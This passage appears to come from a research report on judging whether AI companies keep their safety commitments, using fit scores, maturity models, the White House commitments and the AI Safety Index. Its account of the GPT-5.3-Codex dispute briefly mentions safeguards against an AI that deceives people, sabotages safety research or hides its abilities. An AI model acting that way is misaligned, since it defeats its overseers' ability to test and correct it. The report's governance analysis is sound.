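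Finally, they measured the distance between the actual and the ideal budget and subtracted it from 1. The usual distance is the root mean square. With d for the gap in each area and n for the number of areas:

Distance = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Match = 1 − distance

Sabherwal and colleagues use the example of J. B. Hunt, a trucking company that they classed as a Defender in 2006. Its budget fitted the ideal in four areas, but its spending on outsourcing and maintenance was medium instead of high. Each gap is 0.5, so the squares add up to 0.5. Sabherwal and colleagues give a match of 0.29, which is 1 − √0.5. They did not divide the sum of squares by six in this example, which would give a match of 0.71.

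Both numbers describe the same company. As long as every company has six areas, including the division in the formula doesn't change how companies rank. But because the formula can be written either way, a score has no meaning on its own, and commitments with different numbers of practices can be compared only if the formula includes the division.

### What happened in uncertain industries

The main tests covered 242 companies from 1999 to 2008. Companies with a closer match tended to have a higher market value relative to their assets, even after Sabherwal and colleagues allowed for how much each company spent on IT. They compared each year's match with the following year's performance, and one version of the analysis removed all stable differences between companies. That answers part of Gerow's worry about cause and effect, because companies that are always rich would no longer distort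 the result. But something else, such as a new chief executive, could still improve both a company's IT and its performance.

A close match also made companies' IT spending pay off more in unpredictable, complex industries with little growth, and less in stable, simple and fast-growing ones. The proposed explanation for the lower payoff is rigidity. All seventeen alternative versions of the analysis showed the same pattern, including five that left out one or two areas of spending.

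Jason Thatcher, who co-authored the published meta-analysis, also found in later work that the effect depends on circumstances. According to the Fox School of Business' *Is IT-Business Strategic Alignment Really That Important?*, Thatcher, Dorothy Chau and colleagues found that better structures and processes around IT could help or hurt a company's performance, depending on how closely its business and IT strategies matched.

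Developers of the most advanced AI models work in an industry that is changing and growing quickly. In Sabherwal and colleagues' results, the rapid change would favor a close match, but the rapid growth would count against one. Their outcome was market value, which is not what a safety commitment aims at, so their method is more useful here than their result.

In an uncertain industry, they argue, strategies and systems keep drifting apart, so a company can keep a close match only if its business and IT managers stay closely connected. In a calm industry, the match can last through inertia. If they are right, a match measured at one model release may be gone by the next, so it has to be measured again at each release.

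### An invented example

Sabherwal and colleagues had to decide what an ideal budget looked like for their study. Venkatraman describes another way to set the ideal, by averaging the practices of the best performers. Someone judging a safety commitment needs neither method, because the company has already written down what it intends to do.

A fictional company releases four major models in one year and promises six practices in its framework. One person lists the promises in the framework. Another, who has not seen the first person's notes, uses release dates, published reports and interviews with testers to record what happened.

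| Practice | Promised | Observed | Share kept | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each model for dangerous abilities before release | 4 models | 4 models | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Give testers enough time with each model | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Have outside experts test each model | 4 models | 2 models | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Publish results within 30 days of release | 4 models | 3 models | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
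| Review who can copy the model weights | 4 reviews | 4 reviews | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Retest older models | 2 rounds | 0 rounds | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.5625. Dividing by six and taking the square root gives a distance of 0.51, so the match is 0.49.

The company kept 63% of its promises on average, but the match is lower because squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. If the company had fallen short by 37% on every practice, the match would have been 0.63. Without the division by six, the distance would be 1.25 and the match would be −0.25, which makes no sense as a share.

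Several choices affect the number, and the person doing the calculation should make them before seeing the evidence:

- Weights. Here every practice counts equally. Venkatraman considers equal weights untenable in research on business strategy, since some things matter more than others. If retesting older models counted three times as much as each other practice, the match would fall to 0.33. If testing before release counted three times as much instead, it would rise to 0.56.
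- Doing more than promised. Sabherwal and colleagues count spending too much as a gap, just like spending too little. For a safety practice, it makes more sense to record a gap of zero when a company exceeds its promise. Extra reviews of who can copy the weights should not make up for missing tests.
- Missing evidence. An outsider may be unable to find out how long the testers had, or whether the reviews took place. It is better to calculate the match with the worst and best possible values than to fill the gaps with the company's own assurance. With both practices unknown, the match lies between 0.26 and 0.53.
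- A baseline. Venkatraman recommends checking whether a measured match beats the match with a random profile. The equivalent here is to score a competitor that never made these promises against the same six practices. If it also gets 0.49, the framework may have had little to do with what the first company did.

Suppose a researcher also asks the company's head of policy to rate, from one to five, how well practice matches the framework. The head of policy remembers that the staff tested every model before release and answers four. That answer may be sincere, but it doesn't reflect the missing retests or the weeks the testers lost. The six rows are more useful than either overall score because they show where the company fell short.

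### What to expect when a company grades itself

The older research suggests that AI companies' reports on themselves will overstate how well their practice matches their policy, though this inference goes beyond Gerow's data. A higher correlation shows that managers' answers about the match rise and fall with their answers about other things, not that the answers are too high. If every manager in a study rated the match one point too high, the correlation would not change.

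The case for expecting AI companies to exaggerate depends on motive. Gerow suspected that single respondents exaggerated the match between departments because a close match sounds good. An AI company has stronger reasons to exaggerate, since customers, regulators and its own employees read what it publishes about safety. Zhu's comparison of framework versions modestly supports this. At least on the strict reading, companies describing their revisions identified weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones.

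The figures 0.27 and 0.56 support looking for separate evidence, but they don't measure how large the overstatement will be. They therefore don't justify applying a discount, such as cutting a company's self-assessment in half.

The overstatement is probably smallest where outsiders can check. In the invented example, anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of the published report, so the company can't easily overstate its publication record. It could much more easily overstate how long testers had with a model or how thoroughly someone reviewed access to the weights.

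A company could test the prediction by having the framework's author, an engineer who tested the model and an outside reviewer each fill in the "observed" column for the same release without seeing the others' answers. It would then compare all three sets of answers with dated records. The questions should ask for facts, such as the number of weeks, rather than ratings of how well practice matched policy. The prediction would fail for that company if the framework author's answers matched the records as closely as the tester's did and showed no favorable bias.

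If companies do tend to overstate how well they keep their commitments, a report of falling short is more credible than a report of full compliance. A company that promised its testers four weeks but reports giving them two has little reason to make that up, so the figure can go into the table. If it reports the full four weeks, the entry should wait for a record, such as the dates when testers first had access to the model and when management approved its release.

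## What a maturity score can and cannot tell

Collecting dated records for every promise is slow, and a company may refuse to share them. A single score for the quality of its safety practices would be much easier to use. Maturity models produce such scores by placing an organization on a scale of stages, usually five, from improvised work to documented and steadily improving work. Most organizations rate themselves.

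An outsider needs the score to have predictive validity, meaning that it forecasts an independently measured outcome. A high score should predict, for example, fewer accidents with the company's models, or testers who get the time the company promised them. Researchers have built maturity models for computing since the 1970s but have seldom tested whether the scores predict such outcomes.

### Nolan's stages

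Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School argued in the 1970s that companies go through a fixed sequence of stages as they learn to use computers. His 1979 version has six. A company begins by automating a few clerical jobs (initiation). Other departments then rush to request their own systems, and costs climb (contagion) until managers impose budgets and rules (control). Later the company connects its systems (integration), manages its data as a shared resource (data administration), and ends up with systems that match how the business works (maturity). A manager who knew the company's stage could supposedly predict the next one.

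Two critiques appeared in the same issue of *Communications of the ACM* in 1984. Izak Benbasat and colleagues reviewed the empirical studies and found little support for Nolan's sequence. The features he associated with a mature company did not reliably develop together. John King and Kenneth Kraemer criticized the theory itself for assuming a direction of growth and an end point. They also pointed out that nobody had independently confirmed its main claims.

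Both objections apply to AI safety. If a company's testing, security and oversight develop at different speeds, no single stage describes it. Its safety work also has no natural end point, because its models keep becoming more capable. Procedures that were good enough for last year's model may be inadequate for the next one, even if the company's maturity level hasn't changed. Frontier safety frameworks are meant to solve this by tying safeguards to what a model can do, whereas a maturity level describes only the company.

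### The Capability Maturity Model

The most influential maturity model came out of software engineering. In the late 1980s, Watts Humphrey and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a way to judge its software contractors. The Capability Maturity Model has five levels:

1. Initial. Success depends on the talent and effort of individuals.
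2. Repeatable. Each project has basic planning and tracking.
3. Defined. The whole organization follows a standard process.
4. Managed. Staff measure the process and the quality of the product.
5. Optimizing. Staff use those measurements to prevent defects.

A contractor reached a level only if it met every requirement for that level and all lower levels, so excellent measurement could not make up for poor planning.

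According to *A decade of digital maturity models* (Thordsen and Bick, 2023), later designers copied the number of levels and often their names. Many of them replaced the strict rule with an average or a group judgment.

### Luftman's six criteria

Luftman's *Assessing Business-IT Alignment Maturity* (2000) applied maturity levels to IT–business alignment, drawing on Humphrey's levels, Nolan's stages and his own consulting work. A company receives one of five levels on each of six criteria: initial, committed, established, managed or optimized.

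| Criterion | At level 1 | At level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Business and IT staff don't understand each other's work | Informal contact throughout the company |
| Value measurement | A few technical measures | Shared measures that extend to outside partners |
| Governance | No formal process, and priorities set in reaction to events | Planning integrated across the company and its partners |
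| Partnership | Conflict, with IT seen as a cost | Business and IT adapt to each other |
| Scope and architecture | Basic systems such as accounting and email | Systems that evolve with those of partners |
| Skills | Technical training only, and little reward for taking risks | Training, careers and rewards that cross departments |

A team of business and IT executives scores the company in three to twelve half-day sessions. Each criterion has several attributes, and each attribute has five descriptions, one for each level. Team members rate how well each description fits the company, from 1 for a poor fit to 5 for a strong one. They then discuss their ratings and agree on a level for the criterion.

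Luftman published the ratings of seven organizations. For the first one, these descriptions of its scope and architecture got the highest average ratings:

| Attribute | Best-fitting description | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Role of IT systems | They make business processes possible | 3 |
| Technical standards | Defined | 2 |
| Integration within departments | Integrated across the organization | 3 |
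| Integration across the enterprise | A standard architecture | 3 |
| Integration with other companies | Early tests of the concept | 2 |
| Flexibility | Focused on communications | 3 |

Four of the six attributes point to level 3, and the team settled on level 3. It put the organization at level 2 on each of the other five criteria. The average is therefore:

(2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.17

Luftman's 2000 method doesn't include this last calculation. The team agrees on an overall level through discussion, and here that level would presumably be 2. The team may also give less weight to attributes it considers less important at its company. That makes sense for a company that wants advice, but two companies with the same level may have reached it by different rules.

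Luftman's later work reports averages with decimals, which are easier to compare but can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an AI company rates itself 4 on five criteria and 1 on the sixth, whether anyone can stop a release. Its average is 3.5, but it would be at level 1 under the strict rule of the Capability Maturity Model. Published overall scores also hide differences. Stelling and colleagues' grades put Anthropic and OpenAI one point apart overall but fourteen points apart on governance.

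Luftman valued the assessment more for its recommendations than for the maturity level it assigned, and treated disagreement within the team as a sign of where the problems were. At a large aerospace company, the head of IT complained of "no constructive partnership" while another director described his own organization as a strategic partner of the business. The company assessed its communications at level 2, which on its own would not show that two senior people saw the relationship so differently. An outsider would learn more from the individual ratings than from the level the team agreed on.

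An assessment can also show that a company measures something without acting on it. One software company in the 2000 paper had good measures of user satisfaction and collected them on a single dashboard. It had no formal way of responding when a number looked bad, so Luftman did not count the dashboard as managed. An AI company has the same problem if it tests every model but has not decided what to do about a bad result.

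### The evidence for Luftman's score

As of 2000, Luftman's validation of the model consisted of using it at 25 Fortune 500 companies. More than 80% scored at level 2 with some traits of level 3, so the overall level barely distinguished the companies.

Scores were higher in later samples. *An Update on Business-IT Alignment* (Luftman and Kempaiah, 2008) assessed 197 organizations, placed most of them at level 3, and found that companies with higher maturity tended to perform better. *IT-Business Strategic Alignment Maturity* (Luftman, 2013), a set of slides, gave an average of 3.09 for 378 companies. Companies may have improved, but the sample had also changed. The later one was international, and its regional averages ranged from 2.14 for nine companies in the Middle East and Africa to 3.56 for 73 in Asia. Some of that range could come from how managers in different places use a five-point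 scale.

Luftman, Lyytinen and Ben Zvi (2017) make the strongest claim for the score in *Enhancing the measurement of information technology (IT) business alignment*. Using data from more than 3,000 participants, covering nearly 400 Fortune 1000 companies, they reported "strong nomological and predictive validity". Nomological validity means that a score relates to other measures as theory predicts. They used a statistical method called partial least squares to combine the six criteria into one overall score and estimate how strongly that score is linked to company performance.

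The 2013 slides, which describe a nearly identical dataset of 2,971 participants, give a path coefficient of 0.387 for the link between maturity and performance. The 2017 estimate may differ somewhat. Coefficients in models of this kind are normally measured in standard deviations, so a company whose maturity is one standard deviation above average would be expected to perform about 0.39 standard deviations above average.

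Luftman's slides don't give the share of variation in performance that the model explains, but maturity is the only variable with a marked effect on performance in the diagram of results. If its coefficient of 0.387 is standardized, maturity explains about 15% (0.387²) of the variation. That would be a respectable result in management research, but it is too weak for judging a single company, since other factors account for the remaining 85%.

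Three further points limit what the coefficient can support.

- Statistical significance is a low bar with this many companies. The coefficient has a p-value below 0.001, but in a sample of 378 a simple correlation of only 0.17 would pass the same test.
- The slides don't identify who supplied the performance figures. If the executives who rated maturity also rated performance, the coefficient includes the inflation that Gerow suspected in questionnaire studies.
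- Nothing in the slides indicates that anyone measured maturity first and performance later. Without that order, success may have produced the high ratings. Sabherwal and colleagues' year-by-year comparison avoided part of this problem.

The slides also report that the six criteria had a negligible direct effect on performance. Any link was indirect, through the overall score, so the result gives little guidance on which criterion a company should work on first.

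### What reviews of other maturity models found

Business process maturity models rate how well a company manages routines such as filling an order or paying a claim. For *Business process maturity models* (2016), Tarhan, Turetken and Reijers searched for empirical studies of them from 1990 to 2014 and selected 61 of 2,899 results. Developers had proposed many models, but they called the evidence of the models' validity and usefulness "scarce". They also recommended separating the model from the method of assessment. A list of good practices can be sensible even if the procedure for rating companies against it is unreliable.

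Thordsen and Bick reviewed 64 publications from 2011 to 2022 on digital maturity models, which rate how far a company has gone in rebuilding its business around digital technology. Eleven of the publications were reports by consultancies and industry associations. Only nine of the 64 offered concrete data on whether more mature companies performed better. Five or six of those nine (the paper gives both figures) came from consultancies, which may also sell the assessments.

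The consultancies reported the largest effects. Thordsen and Bick criticize two reports, by Westerman and colleagues in 2012 and by Gill and VanBoskirk in 2016, for using methods that outsiders could not check or repeat. They found only one academic paper with concrete evidence, a study of very small and small Brazilian companies by Santiago da Costa and colleagues. Its methods are transparent, but its results may not hold for larger companies or other countries.

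Thordsen and Bick still defend the models, arguing that a practical tool need not be perfect and that an assessment can start a structured discussion among executives and make them more committed to change. That may well be true, but a questionnaire can improve discussion inside a company without helping outsiders predict how the company will behave. Even as practical guides the models often fall short, since only 23 of the 64 publications recommended specific actions.

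### Why software defects were easier to predict

The best evidence in favor of maturity scores comes from software. In 2000, Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter published a study in *Management Science* of 30 software products from one large IT company. Products built under more mature processes, as rated on the Capability Maturity Model, had fewer defects. Greater maturity took extra work, but having fewer defects to fix saved more work than that, so development time and effort fell overall.

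The main results look like this next to each other:

| Study | Who or what received a score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luftman (2013) | 378 companies | Coefficient of 0.387 between maturity and company performance |
| Westerman and colleagues (2012) | 184 listed companies | Top level 26% more profitable than industry competitors |
| Gill and VanBoskirk (2016) | Companies of 1,039 marketing decision makers | Top group almost three times as likely as the bottom group to show double-digit revenue growth |
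| Santiago da Costa and colleagues (2022) | 346 very small and small Brazilian companies | Maturity correlated with revenue (p = 0.009) and with innovation |
| Harter and colleagues (2000) | 30 software products from one company | Fewer defects, and a net saving in time and effort |

Harter and colleagues had the smallest sample but the most convincing design. They compared products within a single company, so differences in industry, wealth and general management could explain less of the result than in a comparison of hundreds of companies. Their outcome was also close to what the score measures. Planning, reviews and testing exist largely to prevent defects, whereas profit also depends on prices, competitors and luck.

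Defects also have the advantage of being numerous. Suppose a company's products average 200 defects each and a better process cuts this by a fifth, to 160. If defects occur independently, the difference between a product made with the old process and one made with the new has a standard deviation of about √(200 + 160), or 19. The expected difference of 40 is about twice that, so even a single pair of products has a fair chance of showing the improvement.

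Now suppose a company averages two serious AI incidents a year and better safety practices also cut these by a fifth, to 1.6. The expected difference is 0.4, but its standard deviation from chance is √(2 + 1.6), or about 1.9, so one year's data could not reveal the improvement. To detect it as reliably as in the software example, researchers would need about 100 company-years of data with the better practices and another 100 without them. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and they have done so for only a few years.

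The outcome is also harder to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes inconsistent definitions, categories and reporting practices that make incidents hard to compare. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Two rounds of manual review reduced 1,123 possibly relevant cases to 480, which the paper describes as a sample of publicly visible failures rather than a full count.

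A company with mature practices could appear to have more incidents than a careless competitor, because it will probably monitor its models more closely, find more problems and disclose more of them. Better testing likewise uncovers more defects in software, but software companies can at least count defects at the same point in each product's development.

### Maturity models for AI governance

Researchers have also applied the five-level scale to AI. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,000 large organizations around the world. The survey ran in February and March 2024, before most frontier safety frameworks existed, and is now mainly of historical interest. One senior executive answered for each organization, and the researchers calculated two scores from 0 to 100.

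The organizational score covers governance structures, risk management, training and leadership support. Each part is scored 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, depending on how developed it is, and the organizational score is the average of the parts. The operational score covers specific measures against risks, such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A measure scores 100 if it is fully in operation and 0 if it isn't.

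Each score has five levels, and the highest starts at 87.5. On the organizational score, 9% of organizations reached the top level, compared with 0.8% on the operational score. None reached it on both. Reuel and colleagues concluded that formal structures were ahead of practice and warned that organizations might look better prepared than they are.

Decoupling would produce this pattern, but some of the gap comes from the scoring. An organization halfway through introducing every structure and every measure would get 50 on the organizational score and 0 on the operational one, so the two percentages can't show how far practice lagged behind policy.

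A second problem is that the operational score can be lower for an organization that recognizes more risks, even if its protections are the same. The survey covered only measures against risks that the executive had already marked as relevant. Imagine two organizations that each have four privacy measures fully in place and no other protections. The first considers only privacy relevant, so it scores 4 out of 4, or 100, and reaches the top level. The second also recognizes the risks of unreliable results and misuse, for which the survey lists eight more measures in this example, so it scores 4 out of 12, or 33, and falls to the second level from the bottom.

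In the survey, organizations that named more risks had lower operational scores. Reuel and colleagues suggested that risk exposure makes safeguards harder to introduce, but their scoring method could produce the same result without any such difficulty.

The sample also provides little evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models. It consisted mostly of organizations in other industries, and 88% of respondents thought the developers of the underlying models were responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI.

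*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) presents a more recent model, which covers employees' use of personal AI tools at work. The model uses assumed values for some risks, and the paper calls it "directional and parameterized rather than empirical". The paper's proposals for future work include replacing the assumptions with laboratory measurements and tracking organizations as they climb the levels. Such tracking could show whether a higher level leads to different results.

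### A stress test of the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that many organizations use to structure their AI governance. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tested whether following it would lead to better decisions. They had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, play employees of a consumer lender applying the framework to a problem, and did not test it in real organizations.

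The experiment varied three things:

- The employee's role, which was top executive, executive in charge of a business line, middle manager or owner of the AI system.
- The system, which was either a conventional model that scores loan applicants or an AI assistant that helps staff assess applications.
- The problem, which was a poorly justified loan refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or staff who had drifted into relying too much on the system.

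The researchers generated five responses for each of these 24 combinations, 120 in all, and a language model scored them against a written rubric.

All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and identifying who was responsible for what. Only 57 got full marks for creating "governance value", which required information to reach someone with the authority to act and a decision to come back. Only 22 got full marks for plausibly reducing a risk.

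Role made the largest difference to governance value. All 30 responses from top executives achieved it, compared with 18 from business-line executives, 6 from middle managers and 3 from system owners. The staff closest to the system could often see the problem but had no power to stop its use or pay for a correction, so Simons and Broniatowski don't take this as evidence that executives reason better.

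Risk reduction depended more on the type of system. It appeared in 17 of 60 responses about the scoring model but in 5 of 60 about the AI assistant. A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that staff can adjust. The assistant's risks came partly from how loan officers used it, which is harder to measure and correct. None of the 20 responses about overreliance on the assistant got full marks for reducing risk, although 16 had a framework that fitted the system well.

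These results suggest one reason maturity scores might fail to predict accidents. Many maturity assessments give credit for documents, assigned roles and regular reviews. Every simulated employee could produce that kind of activity, so an assessment based on it would have rated all 120 cases about the same. The cases differed only in the later steps.

This is a hypothesis about real companies, and the simulation can't confirm it. The researchers gave the top executives authority, and the rubric gave higher scores for a connection to authority, so the design nearly guaranteed their perfect score. A language model also wrote and judged every response, and "risk reduction" means only that the model rated the account of how a risk would fall as convincing. Simons and Broniatowski list human participants, several raters and organizations of differing maturity as next steps.

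### Using a score that nobody has tested

None of these studies connects an organization's AI maturity score with its later incidents, or shows that a rise in the score changed what engineers did, and there seems to be no other evidence of either link. It is also unclear whether the grades that outsiders give AI companies, such as those in the AI Safety Index, predict either outcome.

A maturity assessment can still suggest what to investigate. If an AI company announces that it has reached level 4, someone judging its commitments can ask for the individual ratings, the evidence for each and the raters' roles. As with any self-report, the low ratings are more credible than the high ones.

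An AI company that wants outsiders to trust its score could copy the design that worked for software. It would score its practices before each model's release, using the same rules every time. After release, an independent team would spend a fixed number of hours looking for ways around the safeguards and count how many it found. After 20 or 30 releases, the company could see whether higher scores went with fewer failures. It would have to account for changes in the models, because more capable models may be easier or harder to break regardless of its practices. Even a clear result would apply only to failures common enough to count, and many commitments in frontier safety frameworks concern disasters that have not happened yet.

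## Checking commitments against public conduct and the law

Outsiders can check, without the companies' help, how AI companies treat their commitments by using public evidence such as model documentation, security policies, release dates and, increasingly, court cases. Several groups have done this for many companies at once, though most could see only what the companies chose to publish.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

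Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the original text. For example, the three indicators for the commitment on model weights are whether the company stores the weights securely, has a program to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

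Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by December 31, 2024. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the combinations, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is roughly halfway between perfect agreement and the 50% or so expected from two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions.

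The average company scored 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The scores varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 4 | 55% |
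| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 17% comes from the paper's summary, in which eleven companies scored zero on securing weights. A detailed table in the same paper gives 23% because Palantir, one of the eleven, has full marks there. Palantir's marks also explain most of the difference between the 52% in the published abstract and the 53% in another version.

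The 92% is inflated. Only eight of the companies build models that produce audio or images, and most of the others got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

### Early signers and late signers

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence. They suspect the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

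Their data offer some support for this. Six of the seven early signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of companies that build the most advanced models, and those six had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average of the September group. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large developer with staff who write safety documents. Inflection is a single case, though, and Microsoft hired away most of its employees in March 2024.

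The commitments also fitted some companies badly. Several signers mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights had little meaning for them. The July text covered only models more powerful than any released at the time, so, read strictly, it did not bind a company that never built one. Wang and colleagues reasonably scored each company's flagship model anyway, which means a low score is not always a broken promise.

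### Do companies keep the promises that pay?

Companies may keep the promises that also serve their business and neglect the others. The seven indicators on public reporting test this fairly cleanly, because they come from one commitment and apply to the same companies. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models, but only five published their safety evaluations.

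Other results are consistent with this. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power, such as a role in approving launches. These steps bring in no customers and can delay a product.

Security of model weights had the worst score, which doesn't fit the idea that companies keep the promises that benefit their business. The weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, so it has a strong incentive to protect them, and this should have been one of the best scores. The score is probably low because companies protect their weights but say little about how, since a detailed description could help an attacker. That suggests a narrower explanation: companies publish evidence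 when publishing it benefits their business.

Even the narrower explanation does not account for the eight companies that scored zero on rewards for outsiders who find flaws. A reward works only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to advertise it. Some of the eight may not want to pay for reports of flaws in their models, or to invite researchers whose findings might embarrass them.

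These scores don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. A company that would have described its model's abilities anyway earned the same point as one that began doing so because of its promise to the White House.

### What a zero means

A zero in this study can mean that the company did nothing, that it acted but published nothing, or that the researchers missed the document. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish. Their method records promises and practice separately, as a measure of fit should, but all the evidence of practice comes from the companies themselves.

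This uncertainty affects how to read the averages. Sixteen companies scored on three weight-security indicators could earn 48 points, and they earned 8, or 17%. If the companies were protecting their weights in the other 40 cases without disclosing it, the true figure would be 100%. The data can't rule out any figure between 17% and 100%.

Public reporting is different because companies promised to publish, so a company that published no safety evaluation did not meet that indicator. The 64% is therefore close to a measure of conduct, and it is the most useful number in the study for judging whether companies did what they promised.

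A point can also give a misleading impression of a company's conduct. Meta earned one on child protection for partnering with child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues deliberately credited constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them.

The researchers were stricter with companies' own claims of success. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program without saying that the program covered its AI systems. The researchers considered Anthropic's page, which lists each of its commitments beside the actions it had taken, a good example for others. Such a page makes checking easier, though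 it is still the company's own account.

A claim sheet can avoid the main weakness of yes-or-no scoring by marking each commitment as kept, late, broken or not disclosed. "Broken" should require evidence that the company failed to act. A commitment with no evidence either way belongs under "not disclosed", unless the company promised to publish something.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026 covers more of what companies do. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Some indicators use outside test results, such as Stanford's safety benchmarks, so they don't rely on companies' own accounts. Staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

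| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

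Letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The gap between Meta and the three leaders is much larger and more informative. Wang and colleagues also placed Meta behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The publisher is an advocacy group that has long called for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several panelists share its concerns, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. The panelists could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed.

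Two of the 37 indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the publisher. One gives credit for answering the institute's survey, and the other for endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organized. These two can't explain the overall ranking, but a company that disagrees with the institute's politics can fairly object to them. Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the method penalizes companies that publish their model weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add.

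The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anyone can check this finding by comparing the old and new documents, as Zhu did, so it doesn't rest on the panel's opinions.

The panel described the changes as moving the goalposts. In the companies' defense, one company's pledge to pause does little for safety if a less careful competitor continues. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause the development of advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But no company has offered to pause first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that all of these offers depend on many companies in several countries stopping together on terms that others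 could verify.

### Commitments missed, late or disputed

Scores across an industry hide individual promises. The four cases below differ in how clearly the company fell short.

- Computing power for safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that, according to people familiar with its work. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and that it was committed to doing it. The company then dissolved the team. Its promise had covered four years without a yearly schedule, so before the team disappeared no one could have named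 the date on which OpenAI broke it.
- Documentation for a new model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google called the release experimental and said the card would come with general availability. It published a short one on April 16. The delay was three weeks, during which the public used the model without knowing how it had done in safety tests.
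- A deadline for a framework. In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The deadline passed on May 10 without any public explanation, as the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, pointed out. xAI published the framework on August 20, more than three months late.
- Safeguards for a risky model. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. For such models, Fortune (2026) reported, the framework calls for protection against an AI that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the text. In its view the extra safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently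 for long periods, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

The first two cases would be easy to classify if the promises had been more exact. The xAI case is the clearest because the company set a deadline and missed it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is the most useful for judging commitments because it concerned the trigger, one of the six parts of a claim. OpenAI explained its reading of the trigger in the safety report released with the model. A company that settles an ambiguity in its own favor on release day may be right about what it meant, but outsiders could not have known that meaning beforehand.

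These cases can't show how often companies break their promises, because journalists and watchdogs look for failures and rarely report that a model card was published on time.

### Commitments kept at a cost

Anthropic is the best example of a company that accepted a loss to keep a commitment. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the Future of Life Institute, it forfeited the contract. This counts against the idea that companies keep only profitable commitments, although Anthropic may have benefited from a reputation for firmness.

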